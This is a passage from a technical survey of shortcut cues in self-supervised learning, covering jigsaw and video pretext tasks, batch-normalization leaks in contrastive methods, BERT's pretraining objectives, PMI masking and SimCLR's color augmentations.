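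Whether a puzzle is too simple also depends on the network. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues varied the number of permutations from 100 to 10,000 while keeping the gap and color treatment. More permutations improved classification on Pascal VOC 2007 by 1.9 points for AlexNet and by 5 points for the larger ResNet-50. Using 16 tiles instead of nine brought no improvement. *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (2019) trains the encoder to produce similar representations regardless of the shuffling, rather than to identify the permutation, so it needs no classifier that grows with the number of permutations. This method also benefited from very large numbers of permutations.

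### Jigsaw puzzles since 2025

Jigsaw pretraining never became a mainstream way to train image encoders. In *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to weaker results than those of contrastive learning and of methods that reconstruct missing parts of an image. They instead use the three-by-three puzzle to further train a model that already understands images and text. The model writes out the order of the tiles and receives a reward for a correct answer, or a smaller one for a partly correct answer. Answers that repeat a tile get no reward, because the model could otherwise get partial credit by giving the same number for every position.

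Wu and colleagues report better perception of fine detail after this training. They also made a video version, in which the model puts six clips from a video in order. They trimmed 5% of the frames from each end of every clip so that the model could not match the last frame of one clip to the first frame of the next. Their image puzzles leave no such gap between tiles, so lines continue from one tile to its neighbor.

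## Clues from video encoding, sound alignment and batch statistics

Some shortcuts appear only when software compresses a recording, cuts it into training examples or groups the examples into batches. People can rarely see or hear these cues, so a suspiciously high score on the pretext task may be the first sign of them.

### Forward and reversed video

In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a video was playing forward or backward. They hoped it would learn, for example, that water falls and people usually walk forward. The network's only input was optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next.

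On UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, the network was right 98% of the time, which is more than the task should allow because many movements look natural whether played forward or backward. People scored only 81% and 83% on two other collections. In a later test, *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), people were right 61.1% of the time on back-and-forth movements and 81% to 85% on other kinds.

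One cue was the black bars at the edges of about 46% of the clips. Compression leaves these bars slightly uneven, and the variations produce different optical flow when the clip runs backward. Setting the bars to pure black lowered accuracy from 98% to 90%.

Camera motion was another cue. Wei, Lim and colleagues took the 1,000 test clips the network was most confident about and grouped them by the network's internal features. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. If camera operators zoom in more often than they zoom out, a clip that zooms out is probably running backward. On the clips that software could stabilize, removing the camera's motion lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%.

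They also suspected compression. Formats such as H.264 often predict a frame from earlier ones, which could leave traces that differ between forward and backward playback. To test this, they collected 16,900 shots that had never been compressed this way, encoded one copy forward and another in reverse, then trained and tested the network on every combination of the three versions. If H.264 revealed the direction, a network trained on forward-encoded video should do much worse on reverse-encoded video, but all nine accuracies fell between 58.1% and 59.1%.

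This result rules out H.264 compression as a source of clues only for a network that receives optical flow. A network that receives pixels might detect compression traces that are missing from the flow. Compression also contributed indirectly on UCF101 by making the black bars uneven.

A longer version of the paper includes a control with simulated billiards. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the simulated physics is the same forward and backward in time, and the network's accuracy was 50%, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 97% with friction and 95% with energy loss in collisions. After training only on simulations, the network correctly classified 85% of 167 real tournament shots, so it had learned something about motion that carried over to real video.

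Removing the cues left only about 147,000 of 1.7 million Flickr videos and 58,000 of 266,000 videos from Kinetics, another collection of human actions. Networks trained and tested on the same cleaned collection scored 81% on Flickr and 79% on Kinetics. When Wei, Lim and colleagues tested each network on the other collection, accuracy dropped to 71% and 73%. The collections show different events, which could explain the drop, but some cues may also have survived the cleaning.

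Pretraining on cleaned UCF101 clips raised action recognition accuracy from 79.3% to 86.3%. No matching run used the original clips, so the experiment shows that the cleaned task is useful but not how much harm the shortcuts would have done.

Researchers now use the task to train models that handle both video and language. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) takes selected UCF101 clips, plays each one forward and in reverse with two seconds of black in between, and asks the model which part is reversed. Anyone who reuses UCF101 this way must deal with the same bars and camera movements. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) also adds questions about playback direction to a model's training.

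### Normal and double speed

*SpeedNet* (Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to tell whether a video was playing at normal speed or about twice as fast. The fast version skipped frames, which can leave traces unrelated to how people or objects move. For example, if compression makes a video's brightness flicker slightly at a regular rate, dropping every other frame changes that rate. A network could then detect the higher speed even in a video of an empty room.

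The size of the movements is a more obvious cue, since skipping frames makes everything move farther from one frame to the next. But a person walking near the camera also crosses more of the picture than one walking far away. A simple network that received only the average amount of motion in each frame was correct about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Benaim and colleagues used three defenses:

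- **Random resizing.** They resized each clip to between 64 and 336 pixels. The resulting blur hides some compression traces, and the changing scale makes the size of a movement less informative.
- **Varied speeds.** They sampled normal clips at 1 to 1.2 times the original speed and fast clips at 1.7 to 2.2 times. Most normal clips therefore also skip some frames.
- **Same-batch training.** They put the normal and fast versions of each clip in the same batch.

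They tested the network on Kinetics, the training dataset, and on Need for Speed, a set of 100 videos filmed at 240 frames per second. To get the usual frame rate from these videos, they had to skip frames for both the normal and the fast versions, so the network could no longer tell the two apart just by detecting skipped frames.

| Defenses | Kinetics | Need for Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 57.4% |
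| Resizing | 90.0% | 57.7% |
| Resizing and varied speeds | 88.2% | 59.3% |
| All three | 75.6% | 73.6% |

Without defenses, the network was almost perfect on Kinetics but barely better than guessing on the new videos. Most of the improvement on the new videos came with same-batch training. Benaim and colleagues do not explain why it works so well, and the table has no run that uses it alone, so its benefit may depend on the other two defenses.

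This comparison detects a shortcut by testing the pretext task on data that lack the suspected cue, so it needs no downstream task. It does not measure how much the shortcut harms the representation. Pretraining with all three defenses improved action recognition on UCF101 from 73.8% to 81.1%, but the paper gives no UCF101 score for a network pretrained without them.

Kim, Cho and Kweon (2019), in *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning with Space-Time Cubic Puzzles*, compared downstream scores. Their network has to put four shuffled blocks of video in order. The blocks come either from neighboring parts of the picture or from successive periods of time. As in the jigsaw task, they left random gaps between blocks to prevent edge matching, but in time as well as space. They also copied one color channel into the other two to hide the color fringes that lenses produce.

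After fine-tuning on UCF101, the network scored 58.7% with neither defense, 61.5% with the color treatment and 63.9% with both. A network trained from scratch scored 42.4%, so the puzzles without either defense provided most of the benefit of pretraining. The defenses also make the training data more varied, which may account for some of the 5.2 points they added.

*The Pulse of Motion* (2026) estimated the true frame rate instead of choosing between two speeds, as a way to check videos from generative models.

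### Traces of resizing in the counting task

Resizing a photograph can also leave traces. In the counting task of Noroozi and colleagues, a network's outputs for the quarters of a photograph must add up to its output for the whole. All the inputs have to be the same size, so the program shrinks the whole photograph by half but leaves the quarters, or tiles, at their original scale. A network that detects the traces of shrinking can satisfy the rule without counting anything.

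Noroozi and colleagues describe how the network could do so with color histograms. Let *h*(**z**) be the share of pixels of each color in an image **z**. The network could output *h*(**z**) when it detects a shrunken photograph and *h*(**z**)/4 when it detects a tile.

Suppose red pixels make up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the four tiles, and therefore 50% of the whole image. A quarter of each tile's share is 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which add up to 0.50, the output for the whole image. The loss also requires the tiles' total to differ from the output for an unrelated photograph, but two photographs rarely have the same histogram, so this solution usually meets that requirement too.

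To make shrinking harder to recognize, Noroozi and colleagues randomly chose one of four standard resizing methods at each training step. This raised the detection score to 51.4, compared with 47.3 to 49.2 for networks trained with only one method.

They also tested whether a network had learned to recognize a particular method. They measured the error as the difference between the sum of the tiles' outputs and the output for the whole, relative to the size of the outputs. A network trained with the Lanczos method had an error of 0.19 when tested with that method, but 1.02 with either of two others. For the network trained with all four methods, the error stayed between 0.29 and 0.37. The Lanczos network had the lowest error on its own method and the lowest detection score, as one would expect if it relied most on the shortcut.

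Mixing methods does not remove the underlying difference, because the program still shrinks the whole photograph rather than the tiles. A network could in principle learn the traces of all four methods.

### Matching sounds to pictures

*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) introduced a task in which a network decides whether a single video frame and a short audio clip belong together. Matching pairs come from the same moment of one video, and mismatched pairs from two different videos. To solve the task as intended, the network must learn to recognize a violin, for example, by both its appearance and its sound.

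Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Objects that Sound*, used this task to train a network for retrieval, such as finding sounds that fit a picture. They found that a seemingly natural way to choose the audio creates a shortcut. For a matching pair, the program picks a frame and takes one second of audio centered on it. At 25 frames per second, the center always falls on a multiple of 0.04 seconds. If the audio for a mismatched pair can come from any point in the other video, its center might fall between two frames, at 3.517 seconds for example.

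The audio in matched pairs was centered on a video frame, and the network appears to have learned to recognize this. Arandjelović and Zisserman think it probably did so through traces of MPEG encoding or of converting the audio's sampling rate, but they did not confirm this. They removed the shortcut by centering the audio in mismatched pairs on frames as well. This lowered accuracy on the pretext task from 87.6% to 81.9% but consistently improved retrieval by 1% to 2%. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the network had used timing to classify some pairs.

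The network classifies a pair using only the distance between the picture and sound representations. To use the timing cue, it would have to place off-center audio farther from pictures, whatever they show. Part of each sound's representation would then encode when the clip began, which may be why retrieval suffered.

Arandjelović and Zisserman found that giving their network 25 frames of video instead of one raised its accuracy on the pretext task from 81.9% to 84.7% but did not improve retrieval. They suggest that the network may have matched changes in motion, such as fingers moving on a guitar, to changes in sound, which requires less understanding of what is making the sound.

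Researchers can also hide the timing by randomly shifting the audio by up to a second in both kinds of pairs, as in the training of the older network from *Look, Listen and Learn*. This doesn't work when the task depends on exact timing. In *Cooperative Learning of Audio and Video Models from Self-Supervised Synchronization* (2018), the audio and visual clips in some mismatched pairs come from the same video, at least half a second apart. A large random shift would make those labels wrong, so researchers need to choose the audio in the same way for both kinds of pairs.

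Some cues cannot be separated from the information a model is meant to learn. *Exploring the Design Space of Representation Learning for Audio Transformations* (2026) trains encoders to represent the effects applied to a recording, not the recording's content. Building batches with hard negatives made the encoders rely less on content. But a compressor, which evens out loudness, changes drums differently from vocals, so any representation of the effect still contains some information about the content.

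### How batch normalization identifies the positive

In contrastive learning, a cue can come from the other images in a batch. Batch normalization, which Doersch and colleagues used to prevent collapse, rescales each value *x* inside the network to

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the corresponding values across the batch. An image's representation therefore depends partly on which images the network processes with it.

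In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) found that this spoiled training in their method, MoCo. MoCo compares the anchor's representation, called the query, with the candidates' representations, called keys. The negative keys come from a queue of earlier batches.

Eight GPUs shared each batch of 256 images to save time, and each GPU normalized its 32 images separately. Without any precaution, a GPU computes the queries for its 32 images and then the keys for other views of the same images. These queries and keys have very similar μ and σ, whereas the negative keys come from different images and have different statistics. The network can then find the positive by matching statistics instead of recognizing what the image shows.

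For instance, normalization turns a raw value of zero into −μ/σ, which reveals the ratio of the whole group's mean to its standard deviation. A zero becomes −0.5 in a group with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, but −1.5 in a group with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

MoCo is especially vulnerable to this problem because the positive is the only candidate from the current batch. In methods that take their negatives from the same batch, a GPU's batch statistics only narrow the choice to the images on that GPU, and the network still has to distinguish between them.

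He and colleagues plotted the first 80 epochs of training with and without a fix. Without it, the network's accuracy in picking the positive quickly passed 99.9%, but its accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbors soon began to fall. They saw the same pattern in a variant that took its negatives from the current batch. A third variant, which stored keys from past batches and used them as positives too, avoided the problem because the query and its positive key did not share statistics.

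### Shuffling, global statistics and layer normalization

Kaiming He and colleagues kept batch normalization but shuffled the images among the GPUs before computing the keys, then restored the original order. An image's query and its positive key therefore get their statistics from different groups of images. This requires several GPUs, because reordering the images on a single GPU does not change μ and σ.

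Chen and colleagues faced the same problem in SimCLR, where one device processes both views of an image. They computed μ and σ across all devices, so every image in the batch shares the same statistics, which no longer help identify the positive. This works because SimCLR takes all its negatives from the current batch. It probably would not be enough for MoCo, whose negatives come from earlier batches with different statistics.

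Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues encountered the problem before either group, in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019). Their network predicts the representations of patches in one part of an image from those of patches in another. Batch normalization made large versions of the network worse at downstream tasks. They suspected that the normalization let information pass between patches that the network was supposed to process separately.

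"Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding" replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation within each example and so passes no information between examples. Adding layer normalization raised linear evaluation accuracy by about 2 points. This change was one of a series of improvements. The gain does not measure the harm done by the leak through batch statistics, because it may reflect easier training.

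*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes another remedy for methods in which only one of two encoders learns directly from the loss. The other encoder can normalize with averages accumulated over many past batches instead of the current batch's statistics. These papers used different networks and tasks, so their scores do not show which remedy is best.

The leak also affects speech data. Rivière, Joulin and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages*, trained a network to predict later parts of a recording from earlier parts. Batch normalization mixed statistics from both parts, which made the task trivial and training unstable. They switched to a normalization that does not share statistics across the recording. Together with several other changes, this raised accuracy in recognizing speech sounds from 65.5% to 68.9%.

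MoCo's way of shuffling did not prevent the shortcut in *GraphMoco* (2023), which represents pieces of compiled software as graphs. Its encoder needs all the graphs in a batch joined into one large graph. *GraphMoco* fixed the problem by shuffling the graphs earlier, while assembling the batch.

An encoder's position codes can also supply a shortcut. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) adapts image encoders to video by training one copy of the encoder to match another. These encoders add a code to each patch to mark its position in the picture, so the copies could match patches by code instead of by content. To prevent this, the paper varies the position codes during training. Without this variation, scores fell by 4.4% to 37.3% on DAVIS, a benchmark for following objects through a video. The paper attributes the drop to the position shortcut and to a partial collapse caused by the shortcut.

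## Language models that matched topics or filled in common phrases

Two shortcuts in text are obvious to any reader, unlike compression traces or batch statistics, which people can barely notice. Passages about the same topic often come from the same document, and the words around a gap often reveal the missing word. Both shortcuts affected BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a text encoder trained on two pretext tasks at once: masked prediction, which hid some of the words, and next-sentence prediction.

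### Next-sentence prediction

Each input joins two segments of text. Half the time, the second segment follows the first in the original document. Otherwise, the program picks it at random, in practice from another document. The model must tell the two cases apart. Devlin and his coauthors hoped this would prepare the model for tasks that depend on how two sentences relate, such as answering questions about a passage.

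Suppose the first segment is "The ferry leaves the harbor at nine." The true continuation is "It reaches the island before noon," and the random alternative is "Enzymes speed up reactions in living cells." A model can reject the alternative because it is about a different topic. It doesn't need to know that "it" means the ferry or that arrivals come after departures. Real segments are usually longer and contain more clues to the topic. BERT was right 97% to 98% of the time on this task.

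Doersch and colleagues had rejected a photographic version of this task because of similar giveaways in lighting and color.

### Replacing topic with order

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, argued that next-sentence prediction combines recognizing a change of topic with judging whether the text is coherent. Topic is easier to learn, and masked prediction already teaches much of it. They replaced the task with sentence-order prediction, which always uses two consecutive segments but swaps them half the time. In the ferry example, the swapped version reads "It reaches the island before noon. The ferry leaves the harbor at nine." The topic is the same in either order, so the model needs other evidence, such as the "It" that refers to nothing earlier.

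The table compares three versions of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. All three used masked prediction and differed only in the second task. The table shows their accuracy on both sentence tasks, then their scores on SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a passage), RACE (school reading exams) and SST-2 (judging the sentiment of film reviews). The average also includes two other downstream tests.

| Second task in training | Next-sentence accuracy | Sentence-order accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE | SST-2 | Average |
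|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 78.1 | 61.7 | 89.9 | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5% | 52.0% | 77.2 | 62.3 | 91.1 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.0 | 64.0 | 90.3 | 80.1 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction could not distinguish correctly ordered segments from swapped ones. Lan and colleagues conclude that it had learned only to detect changes of topic. This conclusion may be too strong, because the model's classifier was never trained to reject swapped segments. Training a new classifier on each encoder's representations would be a better test of what the encoders had learned. The model trained without a second task scored near 50% on both next-sentence prediction and sentence ordering, which suggests that the researchers did not train new classifiers.

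The model trained on order did fairly well on next-sentence prediction, although it had never seen segments from different documents. It also did better than the next-sentence model on the two reading tests, but slightly worse on SST-2, where the inputs are single sentences. Next-sentence prediction raised the average by only 0.2 points over no second task, so it made little difference here.

### RoBERTa's ablation and the input format

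Devlin and colleagues had found that next-sentence prediction helped. When they removed it, accuracy in judging whether a sentence answers a question fell from 88.4% to 84.9%, and scores on two other tests fell by about half a point. But Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), who repeated BERT's training in *RoBERTa*, got higher scores without it. When they dropped the task and replaced the original format with continuous text from a single document, their model's score rose from 78.7 to 79.7 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 64.2 to 65.6 on RACE.

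This comparison changes both the training task and the input format. The next-sentence task requires inputs made of two segments, which are unrelated half the time, and removing the task let Liu and colleagues use continuous text instead. They did not test paired segments without the next-sentence loss. They suspect that BERT's own ablation may have done so, which would explain the disagreement. The input format clearly matters, because the SQuAD 2.0 score fell to 76.2 when they kept the task but used pairs of single sentences instead of longer segments.

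Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020) ran the missing comparison in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*. They trained one model on masked prediction alone, one with next-sentence prediction added, and one on the same split inputs without the next-sentence loss. Splitting the inputs clearly hurt performance. Among models with split inputs, the next-sentence loss helped with tasks that require inference between sentences, especially early in training, but not with other tasks. The two earlier findings are therefore compatible, because next-sentence prediction can help a model trained on inputs that combine unrelated segments, but a model trained without such inputs does better.

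On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, models trained with masked prediction alone averaged 78.8. Adding next-sentence prediction lowered the average to 77.5, while repeated runs typically varied by only about 0.2 points. The models' inputs had at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 512 in RoBERTa, so splitting them may have hurt performance more. With sentence-order prediction, the average was 79.1, which is only 0.3 points above masked prediction alone, so ALBERT's gain may depend on other details of training.

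### When topic is useful

Topic is a shortcut under Noroozi and Favaro's definition only if it doesn't help with the target task. *NSP-BERT* (2021) describes a case where it does help. The method uses BERT's next-sentence classifier to label texts by checking which candidate label fits best as a continuation. It did especially well at sorting news articles and questions by topic without any labeled examples.

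Detecting a change of topic may also help a model ignore irrelevant text. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) reports that placing an unrelated passage before a factual question lowered BERT's accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. BERT's next-sentence classifier classified nearly all of these passages as unrelated. The paper suggests that this ability limited the drop in accuracy, but it did not test a version of BERT trained without next-sentence prediction.

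When Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz added tasks one at a time, the best result came from a task that topic can also help to solve. The model encodes each segment separately and must pick its true continuation from the other segments in the batch, much as in contrastive learning. Adding this task raised the GLUE average from 78.8 to 80.3. They think it helps by grouping texts on similar topics. It also avoids the harm done by splitting an input between two documents, since each input comes from only one. Topic knowledge may therefore have been less of a problem than the way next-sentence prediction taught it.

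### Completing a word or phrase from its neighbors

BERT's other task, masked prediction, has its own shortcut. The program picks 15% of the tokens at random and usually replaces them with a marker, and the model predicts the originals. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "eigenvalue", split into "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". If only "igen" is missing, the model can restore it from the other three pieces without using the rest of the sentence.

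If the program hides each token independently with a probability of 15%, then when it hides "igen", it leaves all three other pieces visible 61% of the time (0.85³) and hides all three only 0.3% of the time (0.15³).

Whole-word masking, which BERT's developers released in 2019, hides all the pieces of a word together. To measure its effect, Levine and colleagues trained models with smaller and smaller vocabularies, which split more words into pieces, and tested them on SQuAD 2.0.

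| Vocabulary size | Average pieces per word | Single-token masking | Whole-word masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

Smaller vocabularies also reduce how much text fits into an input, but this affects both kinds of masking equally, so the growing gap between them is good evidence that single-token masking creates a shortcut.

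With BERT's usual vocabulary, most words are single tokens, so whole-word masking changes little. Fixed phrases create the same problem across words, since a model given "Kuala" can fill in "Lumpur" without using the rest of the sentence. *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) hid random runs of consecutive words, which improved question answering. But a random run often covers only part of a phrase and leaves the rest visible as a clue.

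### Finding phrases with pointwise mutual information

Levine and colleagues wanted to hide such phrases whole. To find them, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words, *a* and *b*, occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(ab) = \log \frac{P(ab)}{P(a) \times P(b)}$$

In a sample of about 50 million words from Wikipedia, "Puerto" occurs 1,938 times, "Rico" 1,311 times and the two together 1,159 times. If the words were independent, they would occur together about 1,938 × 1,311 / 50,000,000 = 0.05 times. The actual count is about 22,800 times that, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), 10.0. The pair "is of" occurs more often, 1,562 times, but it would occur about 19,900 times if its words were independent, so its PMI is −2.5.

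For longer phrases, comparing the whole with its individual words can mislead. "Kuala Lumpur is" scores highly only because "Kuala Lumpur" does. Levine and colleagues therefore consider every way σ of cutting a phrase *w* into shorter parts *s*, and keep the lowest score:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w) = \min_{\sigma} \log \frac{P(w)}{\prod_{s \in \sigma} P(s)}$$

"Kuala Lumpur is" drops from about 43,000th to 1,600,000th among three-word phrases because cutting it before "is" gives a low score. "Editor in chief" rises from about 210,000th to 33,000th because no cut divides it into unrelated parts.

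"PMI-Masking: Principled Masking of Correlated Spans" uses a list of 800,000 phrases of two to five words, which cover about half of the tokens in the training text. During training, the method treats each listed phrase as a unit and hides whole units until 15% of the tokens are hidden.

### What hiding whole phrases gained

The table compares three models of the same size after a million training steps. The last column gives each model's perplexity when predicting a single missing token. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

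| What the program hid | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE | GLUE | Single-token perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 79.6 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 2.96 |
| Random spans | 80.3 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 4.30 |
| High-PMI phrases | 81.4 | 70.1 | 84.1 | 21.85 |

The model with the best downstream scores was by far the worst at BERT's original task, partly because it had rarely been trained to restore one word of a phrase when the others were visible.

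Hiding common phrases regardless of their PMI worked less well. In separate measurements on SQuAD 2.0, a model trained that way scored 79.7, compared with 81.3 for PMI masking and 79.3 for single-token masking. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing words that predict one another.

PMI masking's advantage over random spans on SQuAD 2.0 shrank with longer training. After 2.4 million steps on the same text, PMI masking scored 83.3 and random spans 83.1. With about three times as much text, the gap was 1.1 points. On a fixed amount of text, the shortcut may mainly slow learning, since part of the model's training goes to words it can already guess.

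Predicting words from their neighbors also teaches a model some grammar, even though what it learns can look like shallow word association. Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, extracted the statistical dependencies between words that a model had learned from random masking. By linking the most strongly dependent words in each sentence, they recovered 58.7% of its grammatical links, compared with 55.9% for a classic method of parsing without labels.

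### Masking choices in newer text encoders

Hiding more tokens also weakens the shortcut. At a masking rate of 40%, the other three pieces of "eigenvalue" would all stay visible only 22% of the time. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that 40% worked better than 15% for large models, and that single-token masking needed a higher rate than span or PMI masking. This fits the shortcut explanation, but a higher rate also gives the model more predictions to learn from. *Avey-B* (2026) tested rates from 10% to 50% and found that 20% to 30% worked best for most tasks.

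Whole-word masking matters more in languages whose words usually span several tokens. *Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining* (2026) explains that BERT's tokenizer splits Chinese into single characters, so a model can often guess a hidden character from the rest of the word. *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking* (2025) reports that hiding whole words helped with word-level tasks.

*MoganBert-TR* (2026) chose single-token masking for a Turkish encoder without training a whole-word version for comparison, on the grounds that whole-word masking could affect at most 41% of the training text. That is a weak reason to skip the test. A share that large implies more tokens per word than in Levine's experiment, where whole-word masking gained 1.7 points at only 1.22 tokens per word, although the result might differ for Turkish.

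Another way to avoid masking easy words, without a list of phrases, is to mask the tokens that a model is most uncertain about. This would usually leave "Lumpur" unmasked after "Kuala". Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges (2026) used this method in *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* and reported an average improvement of 5% on GLUE.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that training on next-word prediction and then masked prediction worked better than masked prediction alone. Next-word prediction includes just as many easy phrase completions, but the model predicts every word, so the easy ones don't take the place of harder ones.

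Reliance on nearby words may also become more harmful as encoders grow. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) found that larger BERT-style models predicted hidden tokens better but had worse representations. In linear evaluation on GLUE, a model with 239 million parameters scored 67.4 and one with 1.21 billion scored 64.6. Dervishi and colleagues suspect that the representations stay too close to the local information needed to predict each hidden token.

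CrossBERT, an alternative to BERT, gives the encoder only the visible tokens and uses a small separate network to predict the masked ones, a design borrowed from masked image encoders. It scored 73.8 in linear evaluation, compared with 67.4 for a BERT of similar size. After fine-tuning, the two were almost equal, at 86.6 and 86.4. The improvement in linear evaluation does not show that phrase completion caused BERT's lower score, because BERT's last layers could specialize in predicting tokens of any kind. ELECTRA, an older encoder that learns to detect replaced words instead of predicting masked ones, scored 76.9 in the same linear evaluation.

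## Color histograms in contrastive learning and the augmentations that removed them

Two crops of one photograph usually share their colors, so in contrastive learning an encoder can match them by color without recognizing anything in the picture. SimCLR, a method by Chen and colleagues, counters this by randomly distorting the colors of each crop.

### Why crops of one photograph look alike

To make a view, SimCLR cuts out a random rectangle that covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and flips it left to right half the time. It then distorts the colors and, half the time, blurs the result.

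Cropping alone creates demanding tasks. If one crop shows a whole dog and the other only its ear, the encoder has to relate a part to the whole. If the crops lie side by side, it has to relate neighboring regions, somewhat as in the patch-position task. Earlier contrastive methods needed special network designs to create such tasks.

But the crops also share a color histogram, a count of how many pixels have each color, regardless of position. A photograph of a dog on a lawn is mostly green, and so are most of its crops. Chen and colleagues plotted pixel-intensity histograms for several crops of two photographs, and the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart.

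A rough description of color might even be enough to solve the full task. With its largest batches, SimCLR has to pick the right partner from 16,383 candidates, which takes about 14 bits of information. An encoder that recorded only a view's average red, green and blue, each at one of 32 levels, could in principle distinguish 32,768 images. Real photographs are not spread evenly over those combinations, but a histogram contains much more detail than three averages.

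Chen and colleagues showed that color histograms can distinguish images and that color distortion greatly improves the representation, but they only conjectured that the two findings are linked. They did not test whether an encoder trained without color distortion had learned histograms, so their results do not prove that networks use this cue.

### Single and paired augmentations

The conjecture came from a grid of experiments that compared augmentations alone and in pairs. The augmentations included cropping, rotation, blanking out part of the image, color distortion, blur and Sobel filtering, which keeps mainly the edges. ImageNet photographs differ in size, so the researchers had to crop all of them. To study the other augmentations separately, they cropped both views but applied the augmentation being tested to only one.

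No single augmentation produced a good representation, even though the network picked out the positive almost perfectly. Pairs of augmentations made the task harder and the representation much better. The best pair was cropping and color distortion.

A shortcut would let a model match crops almost perfectly while learning poor features, and the batch-normalization leak in MoCo produced the same pattern. This pattern alone doesn't show which cue the model used, since two crops of a photograph can also share textures or camera noise. The success of color distortion suggests that the cue was color, although the distortion also changes brightness and contrast.

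In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a version of MoCo on 100 ImageNet categories. With color distortion in both views, it scored 81.0% in linear evaluation. When they left the query view unaugmented and distorted only the other view's colors, the score fell to 74.9%. They think the undistorted colors made it very easy to spot the same photograph among the candidates. Chen and colleagues also distorted only one view in their grid, and they acknowledge that this lowered its scores.

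### Stronger distortion for SimCLR and for supervised training

SimCLR's color distortion has two steps. Color jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of 80% of views, and the second step turns 20% of views gray. The random choices are independent across steps and views, so a view keeps its original colors 16% of the time and both views of a pair do so only 2.6% of the time. In 36% of pairs at least one view is gray, so hue cannot help match them.

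Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the jitter and trained a supervised network with the same augmentations for comparison. Both networks were ResNet-50s, and the table shows their accuracy on ImageNet.

| Augmentation | SimCLR, linear evaluation | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Color strength 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| Color strength 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| Color strength 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
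| Color strength 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Color strength 1, with blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment | 61.1% | 77.1% |

AutoAugment, an existing set of augmentations found by searching for high supervised accuracy, worked best for the supervised network, but SimCLR did better with cropping and strong color distortion.

Supervised accuracy declined partly because these networks trained for only 90 epochs (passes through the data). After 500 epochs, a supervised ResNet-50 scored 76.2% with cropping alone, 76.5% with added color distortion and 76.7% with blur as well. Strong distortion therefore has little effect on supervised accuracy with longer training.

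The table probably understates the importance of color distortion for SimCLR. In the published code, the strength setting controls only the jitter, so 20% of views turn gray even at the weakest setting. The rise from 59.6% to 63.2% therefore measures only the gain from stronger jitter over a baseline that already distorts color.

### From adding variety to choosing the cues

In supervised learning, augmentation mainly adds variety to the training data. A tinted photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog". Training on labels already discourages the network from relying on tint, because dogs appear in pictures of every tint, and the tinted copies help it learn this from fewer photographs.

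Contrastive learning has no such label. The positive pair is the only information about what should count as the same, and the encoder can use anything the two views share to match them. Changing the augmentation therefore changes the task. The encoder can match views by their color histograms if both keep their colors, but it needs something else if their colors differ at random. This would explain why color distortion helps SimCLR so much and a supervised network so little.

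Chen and colleagues treated the choice of augmentations as the design of the task. Earlier researchers had also removed cues, by leaving gaps between jigsaw tiles and dropping color in the patch-position task, but as repairs to tasks they had already designed. Adding more augmentations soon brought smaller gains. Sobel filtering, further color changes and motion blur raised the accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-50 from 69.3% to 70.0%, and two wider networks gained only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

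### How much two views should share

If augmentation determines which cues can solve the task, researchers need a way to decide which cues to leave in. *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun et al., 2020) proposed the InfoMin principle, under which two views should share the information that the downstream task requires and as little else as possible.

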